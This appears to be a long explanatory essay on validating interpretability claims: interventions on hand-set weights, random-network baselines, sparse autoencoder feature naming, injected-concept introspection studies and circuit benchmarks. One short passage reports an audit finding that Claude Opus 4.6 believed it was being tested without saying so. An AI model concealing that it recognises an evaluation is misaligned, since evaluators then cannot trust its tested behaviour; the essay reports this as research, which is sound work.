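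In January 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including developers of distributed alignment search, published a reply showing that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The reply is a good reason not to reject a direction just because it has a disconnected part. In the example, however, a successful swap is still not evidence of how the model normally works. Replacing the whole activation takes one extra run and is worth doing whichever side is right.

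### Several labels with perfect scores

The wrong labels for the adding network failed once the inputs varied enough, but only because $L$ held a single sum. Suppose instead that $L$ holds all three digits as separate entries, $(x, y, z)$, and the last layer adds them.

To test the label $x + y$, a researcher can swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping from (4, 7, 9) into (1, 2, 3) raises $x + y$ from 3 to 11 by adding 4 to each of the first two digits. The result is (5, 6, 3), so the output is 14, as the label predicts. To test $y + z$, the researcher swaps along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and gets (1, 7.5, 8.5), with an output of 17, again as the label predicts. Both labels pass for every pair of inputs, but the network adds all three digits in one step, rather than adding two of them first as each label implies.

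Such ties become a bigger problem when researchers allow more flexible translations from activations to the algorithm's variables. The translation here was linear. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that with unrestricted translations, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. Roughly, the translation can recover the original input from the activation, run the claimed algorithm on it, and choose a new activation that makes the network give the required answer. The translation then performs the computation that the label attributes to the network. Allowing only simple translations prevents this, but it assumes that networks store their variables in a simple form, and the three digits show that ties can remain.

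Redundancy inside a network also produces ties between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1, components $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If a researcher sets either component to zero, the other still produces the right output. The explanations "$A$ does it", "$B$ does it" and "both do it" therefore all pass this test. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves the first two tied.

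More varied interventions help. If $X$ is 0 and the researcher sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, which the explanation "$B$ does it" fails to predict. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out "$A$ does it" in the same way, leaving only "both do it". In general, if some explanation predicts the result of every intervention exactly, adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that do.

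It was obvious which interventions to add in this example, but in a large network nobody knows in advance, because a second pathway may be active only in some contexts. Maxime Méloux and colleagues, whose results the paper summarises, searched very small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many remained even when they required each explanation to be both faithful and as small as possible. So if a designer shows that "importance" predicts the result of every swap, that label fits, but other labels may well fit too.

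### Labels that fit untrained networks

Some of Méloux and colleagues' explanations were for networks with random parameters. An explanation that fits such a network as well as it fits a trained one is poor evidence about what the trained one has learned, as is an attribution map that looks the same after scrambling.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one:

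$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper tried this on three sets of probes, using 100 randomised networks for each set. The first set predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. These probes did far better than guessing in every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT in any layer. The second set predicted parts of speech, and these probes were significantly better than those on randomised copies only in the middle layers.

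The third set predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations, which other researchers had taken as a sign of an internal map of the world. Here the paper kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end. The trained layers did somewhat better, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. The model seems to add some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

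BERT may still contain information about sentiment despite the first result. Even random layers pass on a good deal about which words a review contains, and a word such as "awful" may be all that a probe needs. But the probe's accuracy can't show that training taught BERT to work out the sentiment. The choice of random network also matters, because randomising everything tests whether training contributed at all, while randomising only the later layers tests whether they added anything to the embeddings.

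Random networks are also a useful comparison for hand-set weights. If a designer multiplies one input by 0.8 and another by 0.2, the first will tend to have the larger effect even when every later parameter is random. Part of any positive correlation between the weights and the effects of removing inputs therefore comes from the multiplication itself. Measuring the same correlation in copies of the network with random parameters would show whether training strengthened, weakened or did not change the correlation.

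The paper rightly calls this a low bar. If the trained model had learned to favour recent messages, the label "recency" would pass the comparison with a random network as easily as "importance" does.

### Names for sparse autoencoder features

Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters and on trained transformers. The features looked about as interpretable in both cases, and the usual automated scores were nearly the same.

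To name a feature, a language model typically reads the passages in which the feature is most active and suggests a description. A second model then receives only the description and predicts which new passages will activate the feature. The description scores highly if these predictions are accurate. This can happen even in a random transformer, because its activations still depend on the words in the text. The score does not measure whether any later layer uses the feature.

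Even as a measure of when a feature is active, the score can make a description look more accurate than it is. Suppose the test uses equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, and the second model gets 90% of each right. If the feature is active on only 1 token in 1,000, then among 100,000 ordinary tokens the model will correctly label 90 as active and wrongly label 9,990 as active, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its positive predictions will be right.

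Researchers can find out what a feature does by steering with it and reading the model's output. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov (2025) scored features on how well they capture a pattern in the input and on how recognisable their effect on the output is. Few features scored high on both. Filtering out features with low output scores made steering work two to three times better. A name based on the text that activates a feature is therefore often a poor guide to its effect on the output, as with the Llama neuron that promoted the word "John". A feature may need one name for what activates it and another for its effect, and only the second bears on whether the feature is important.

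A newer approach has a model write a separate description for each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation into text and the other to turn that text back into an activation (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, but not explicitly for readable or faithful descriptions.

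The descriptions nevertheless grew more informative during training and began to include facts the context implied, such as a user's occupation. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods.

That extra step is necessary because reconstruction can't determine what the words mean. If both copies consistently used "nurse" for pilots and "pilot" for nurses, they would reconstruct the activations just as well, but every description of a nurse or a pilot would be wrong. A complete swap seems unlikely because both copies start as ordinary language models, but the reward wouldn't penalize it.

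### Models that report an injected concept

Researchers can also ask a language model to label its own internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added vectors for known concepts to models' activations and measured the effect on the models' self-reports. In some cases a model reported the injection and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The injection clearly causes these reports, but researchers disagree about whether the process that links the two should be called "introspection".

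*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the mechanism behind this awareness in open models. It separates detecting an injection from identifying the injected concept, because identification may need no self-knowledge. Adding a "bread" vector to a late layer, for example, directly makes the word "bread" more likely. To detect an injection, a model has to answer "yes" when there is one and "no" when there isn't.

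Google's Gemma3-27B could do this to a limited extent. At one injection strength, it detected 10.8% of injections and made no false reports. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the same model said "yes" in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had happened. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, the post-trained model's detection rate rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false reports. They suggest that training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses accurate reports.

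The paper traces detection to two groups of features. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" by default. "Evidence carriers" are features in layers soon after the injection that respond to the disturbance and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on the same gates.

Another possible explanation is that some vectors push the model towards saying "yes". To test this, the researchers divided 500 concepts into those that Gemma often detected and those it usually missed, and computed the average difference between the two groups' vectors. Replacing the often-detected concepts' values along this direction with the other group's lowered their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing everything except this direction lowered it to 44.4%, so a single direction can't be the whole explanation.

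They also steered with the difference between two concept vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. In 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts, both directions triggered a report, which could not happen if steering only pushed the model along one line towards "yes".

These results rule out the simplest form of the rival explanation, but almost any sufficiently strong disturbance could still produce a "yes". The gate circuit fits that description fairly well, since the carriers respond to disturbances in many directions and naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The label "disturbance detector" therefore fits the circuit at least as well as "introspection".

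If an injection only disrupts the model, it should also change the answers to questions unrelated to injected thoughts. The blog post *Introspection or entropy* tests whether injections make "yes" more likely on unrelated factual questions. It argues that introspection requires a model to read its own internal state and represent that state as its own, and concludes that current open models do neither. In its analogy, people who learn they are angry only by seeing their face in a mirror have not introspected.

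Other evidence is harder to explain as disruption. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that almost always denied that anything had been injected, although its middle layers contained clear signs of having detected an injection. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised correct reports of an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false reports by only 0.6 percentage points. It also raised the information that the model's internal signals carried about which of nine concepts had been injected, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Random noise would carry no such information, but the signal was far from complete, since perfectly identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes 3.17 bits.

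Knowing which concept is present does not show that a model's report of it depends on the model's internal state. The post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* discusses a problem called causal bypassing, in which an intervention causes an accurate report through a path that does not run through the state the report describes. For example, a "bread" vector could make the model more likely to write "bread". The post tested a range of injection strengths and layers and found no case that met Lindsey's strict criteria.

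In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The models could seem to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one. For instance, if a model guesses its temperature from how erratic its own text looks, another reader could work out the same thing.

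In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much several explanations that don't involve introspection could account for. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent self-knowledge and generally weaken the case for introspection, at least if one doesn't assume from the start that training is likely to produce it. Shiller considers the question open because the most plausible candidates are proprietary models that outsiders can't examine in this way, and places the burden of proof on the researchers who can examine them.

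The gate circuit and Shiller's conclusion are compatible. The circuit could be an entirely correct account of how an injection leads to a "yes" even if "introspection" overstates what the model does. The term would be better supported if a model could also report ordinary internal states that were not injected, and do so more accurately than another model given the same text and the same amount of computation.

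## How to test one hand-assigned weight from start to finish

Ablations, probes and swaps can produce different results for the same hand-set weight. The two three-input models described earlier are small enough to show how those results fit together. Both have fixed weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and learn to predict the plain sum of their inputs. Model A has a separate multiplier for each input and ended up with effective weights of 1, 1 and 1, while model B has one shared multiplier and ended up with 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22.

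### Writing down the prediction

A designer who calls these weights "importance" could mean that the first input is the most useful for the task. That is false for both models, because the correct output counts all three inputs equally. The designer could also mean that the finished model relies most on the first input and least on the third, because of the weights. This second claim needs testing, and it makes two predictions:

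1. Removing the first input changes the output most, and removing the third changes it least.
2. If the designer assigns the weights in a different order and trains the model again, the order of the effects changes too.

If either prediction fails, the claim is wrong.

The researcher should also decide in advance how to make each change and how to measure its effect. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six of these choices, including which components to change and what to replace them with. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) adds that researchers should choose where to intervene before seeing the results of any intervention, and should analyse the final test data only once.

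Here the measure is the mean squared change in the output. The inputs are independent and have a variance of 1, so if an intervention changes the effective weights from $e_i$ to $e'_i$, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y}' - \hat{y})^2\right] = \sum_i (e'_i - e_i)^2$$

### Running the tests on both models

The first four rows of the table give the mean squared change in the output, and the last two give the effective weights after retraining.

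| Test | Prediction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the weight of 0.6 to zero | Largest change | 1 | 1.70 |
| Set the weight of 0.3 to zero | Medium change | 1 | 0.43 |
| Set the weight of 0.1 to zero | Smallest change | 1 | 0.05 |
| Swap 0.6 and 0.1 without retraining | Output changes | 25.7 | 2.36 |
| Swap 0.6 and 0.1 and retrain | Order reverses | 1, 1, 1 | 0.22, 0.65, 1.30 |
| Use equal weights and retrain | Effects become equal | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

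Model B passes every test and model A fails the first prediction, but the swap without retraining affects A about eleven times as much as B. After the swap, A's third multiplier, which is 10, multiplies a weight of 0.6. The third input's effective weight rises from 1 to 6, which adds 25 to the total. The first input's effective weight falls from 1 to 0.17, which adds only 0.69. Model A therefore depends heavily on the exact values of its weights, even though they don't rank its inputs by importance. Someone who ran only this test could easily conclude that the label was right.

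Retraining removes that dependence in model A. It learns multipliers of 10, 3.33 and 1.67 with the swapped weights, and multipliers of 3 with equal weights of one third. In both cases it computes the same function as before. Model B follows the new order of the weights after the swap, and with equal weights its $R^2$ rises from 0.72 to 1.

The result also depends on what the researcher measures. Swapping the weights in B without retraining changes the output by 2.36 but leaves $R^2$ at 0.72, so a researcher who measured only $R^2$ would report that the swap had no effect. $R^2$ stays the same because the two inputs play the same role in the task, and effective weights of 1.30 and 0.22 therefore cause the same total error in either order.

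The ranking also depends on whether the weights change by equal percentages or equal amounts. Reducing each weight by 10% measures how much each input contributes, and gives the same ranking as setting each weight to zero. Subtracting 0.05 from each weight in turn measures how strongly the model amplifies that weight. This gives changes of 0.007, 0.028 and 0.25 in A, the reverse of the designer's order, and 0.012 for all three weights in B.

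Even a model that passes the first three tests needs the retraining tests. Suppose a model with separate multipliers learns to predict $0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3$ instead of the plain sum. Its multipliers are all 1, and zeroing the weights gives changes of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, in the predicted order. If the designer swaps the first and third weights and retrains the model, the multipliers become 6, 1 and 0.17, and the model computes the same function as before. The original weights matched what the model relies on only because the designer guessed the task correctly.

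### What each outcome permits

Huang sorts claims about a model's components into five ascending levels: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Huang places the five GPT-2 heads from the copying experiment at the third level because they were not clearly specific to copying. For hand-set weights, a fourth-level claim would be that the weights determine how the model ranks its inputs, not merely that they affect the output.

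| Result | Rung | What it permits someone to claim |
|---|---|---|
| The output rises and falls with a weight that varies between inputs | Correlation | The weight and the output go together |
| A probe recovers the weight from a later layer | Decodability | Information about the weight reaches that layer |
| Changing the weight changes the output more than comparable changes do | Intervention effect | The finished model responds to the weight (A and B) |
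| Removal effects follow the weights, but retraining with other weights leaves them the same | Intervention effect | The weights describe what the model relies on but do not cause it |
| Removal effects follow the weights, and also follow new weights after retraining | Specific contribution | The weights determine which inputs the model relies on most (B) |
| An account of the later computation also predicts the size of each effect | Mechanistic role | The weights have this effect for a known reason (in B, the shared multiplier cannot cancel them) |
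| The output does not change | None | This intervention found no dependence |

A weight's rung on the ladder shows how much someone knows about it, and that knowledge may be evidence against calling the weight "importance". For example, the mechanism in model A is completely known, and it cancels the weights.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses an older three-rung ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, and puts both ablation and activation patching on the second rung. Huang's version is more useful here because it distinguishes a weight that merely affects the output from one that does what its name suggests.

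The conclusion in the last row of the table is deliberately weak. Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed test shows only that a claim is "not established", since the model may use the information through a route the intervention did not affect. In this test, the change must also be large enough to detect, because a change of 0.05 in B's output could easily be lost in the noise of a larger experiment.

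*Position* (2026) argues that researchers who make causal claims about a network's internals must disclose the assumptions behind them. One assumption here is that the inputs vary equally. If the trained model B later received third inputs ten times as large, the third input's effective weight would still be 0.22, but removing that input would change the output by 4.73, far more than removing the first. "Least important" would then no longer describe the third input's effect.

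### What a large model adds

Nobody can calculate the right answer for a large model in advance, so a researcher needs to know how big an effect any similar change would have. A useful control is to assign the same weights to the inputs in a random order. With three inputs, the effects will match the weights by luck about one time in six. If the researcher trains five copies from different random seeds and draws a new order for each, all five will match by luck only about once in 7,776 attempts.

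Random orders also help rule out recency as an alternative label, because the largest weight no longer always goes to a customer's last message.

Eftekharizadeh's experiment shows that controls have to resemble the real intervention closely. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a "domain expert" had chosen a wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then explained their answers, and Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue.

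In the strongest case, a direction in the activations predicted the cue with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and changing the activations along it had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which cue the direction represented. Comparing against the random direction alone would not have shown this.

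Control edits also need to be the same size as the real edits. Eftekharizadeh found that scaling two directions to the same length does not ensure this. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. The swap in model A is a simple example of this problem. It changes two weights by 0.5 each, but it changes their contributions to the output by very different amounts.

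Ranking the components again on held-out data tests whether the ranking is stable. In Huang's study, the rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.974. But an ablation that removes the wrong quantity could produce an equally stable ranking.

Changing a weight by several different amounts shows whether the output changes linearly with it. In models A and B it does, so the effect of a 10% reduction predicts the effect of removing the weight completely. If the relationship is not linear, the researcher should report the range over which the conclusion holds.

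Retraining takes the most compute. A designer who can't retrain the model can still test whether the finished model relies more on inputs with higher weights, but can't tell whether the weights caused this.

### Testing the methods on models with known answers

A researcher can check the code for these tests by running it on models A and B and comparing the results with the table. Researchers can check more complicated methods in the same way, using larger models with known answers.

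Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP marks each "x" with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks. A method for finding this model's important parts should pick out these two components and the connections between them, which together form a circuit.

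ACDC, which tries removing each connection and keeps those that matter, passed this test. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that, when ACDC replaced removed signals with zeros, it recovered the 10 connections in this circuit and the 15 in another that reverses a list. But compiled models are unusually easy to analyse. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that most of these models' weights and activations are zero, unlike those of ordinary networks.

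Gupta and colleagues trained 86 relatively realistic transformers to follow known algorithms. During training, they swapped components' activations between inputs. Swapping a component that had been assigned a step of the algorithm had to change the output as it would in the algorithm, while swapping any other component had to leave the output unchanged. Without the second requirement, components with no assigned step still influenced the answers.

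On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly did better than a method that learns which components to mask, although earlier comparisons had found little difference. But the benchmark may favour ACDC, because the masking method relies on gradients, which were very small in these models. The gradients may have become so small because training continued until the models passed every swap test. Setting components to zero also revealed effects outside the known circuits, so either the circuits are not quite correct or zero is a misleading replacement. The known circuits are therefore most reliable for the kind of swap used in training.

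A method for ranking a model's connections can even do worse than guessing. Researchers often score these methods by AUROC, the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. Random rankings should score about 0.5. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, included one model with a known circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. On that model, the best method scored 0.81 by estimating the effects of swaps from gradients averaged over several steps. Swapping connections one at a time to measure each effect exactly scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores.

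Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for the exact method, which is slow, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many connections together. The same method was among the best on GPT-2, so its failure on one small model is weak evidence against it, but stronger evidence that measuring each part exactly does not necessarily identify the circuit.

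Newer methods score higher. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise circuits, using 25 models with known circuits. It reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 other models. The network may have partly learned how such models are built, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this kind.

Researchers can also use known circuits to find faults in the scores they use when the correct circuit is unknown. To compute one common score, they replace everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how closely the output matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size and checked whether the one with the better score also gave the model's answers more often on new prompts. For a task about comparing years, the worse circuit scored higher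 in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

In one InterpBench model, scoring with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons involving the known mechanism. The circuit ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Geng and colleagues always judged which circuit was better using replacements from other prompts, which gives scores based on such replacements an advantage. Those scores still made mistakes on all 14 tasks. In 96 of 100 selected cases, restoring some of the intact model's signals corrected the mistake, which supports their explanation that the replacements disturb the parts under test.

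Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built *Pando*, the benchmark closest to the question of importance scores. They trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. For each model, they chose a rule that used between one and four of the facts. An accurate importance score should therefore be higher for those facts than for the others.

Gradients and a related method called relevance patching separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.79, while scores based on sparse autoencoder features were no better than chance. Another method treats each layer's activations as the model's final output. The identity of the fact being scored explained 47% of the variation in this method's scores, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2%. Such scores can look meaningful because they differ consistently between facts, even though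 they contain almost no information about the decision.

Sparse autoencoders also did badly on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made some features much more common than others, as in real models. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on larger and more realistic artificial data. One type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise without learning the true features.

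*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies this kind of check to the benchmarks. Its comparison includes a perfect autoencoder that uses the true features and three damaged ones with random or shuffled weights. A benchmark that doesn't distinguish the perfect autoencoder from the damaged ones is no use for ranking autoencoders in between.

Researchers can also test the naming step. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 known circuits and asked them to describe 163 components. The best agent chose the right one of five general roles 79% of the time, while always guessing the most common role would have been right 44% of the time. Specific descriptions were less reliable, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but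 often failed to test them properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run. Newer models have since replaced the ones behind these agents and may do better.

None of these benchmarks includes a fixed weight that training can cancel, as training does in model A. The planted rules in *Pando* would be a good starting point for building one. A researcher could multiply each fact's vector by a hand-set weight before training, and in only half of the models give the largest weights to the facts used in the rule. A test of the label "importance" should then tell the two halves apart. Retraining with new weights would show whether the weights had any influence of their own.
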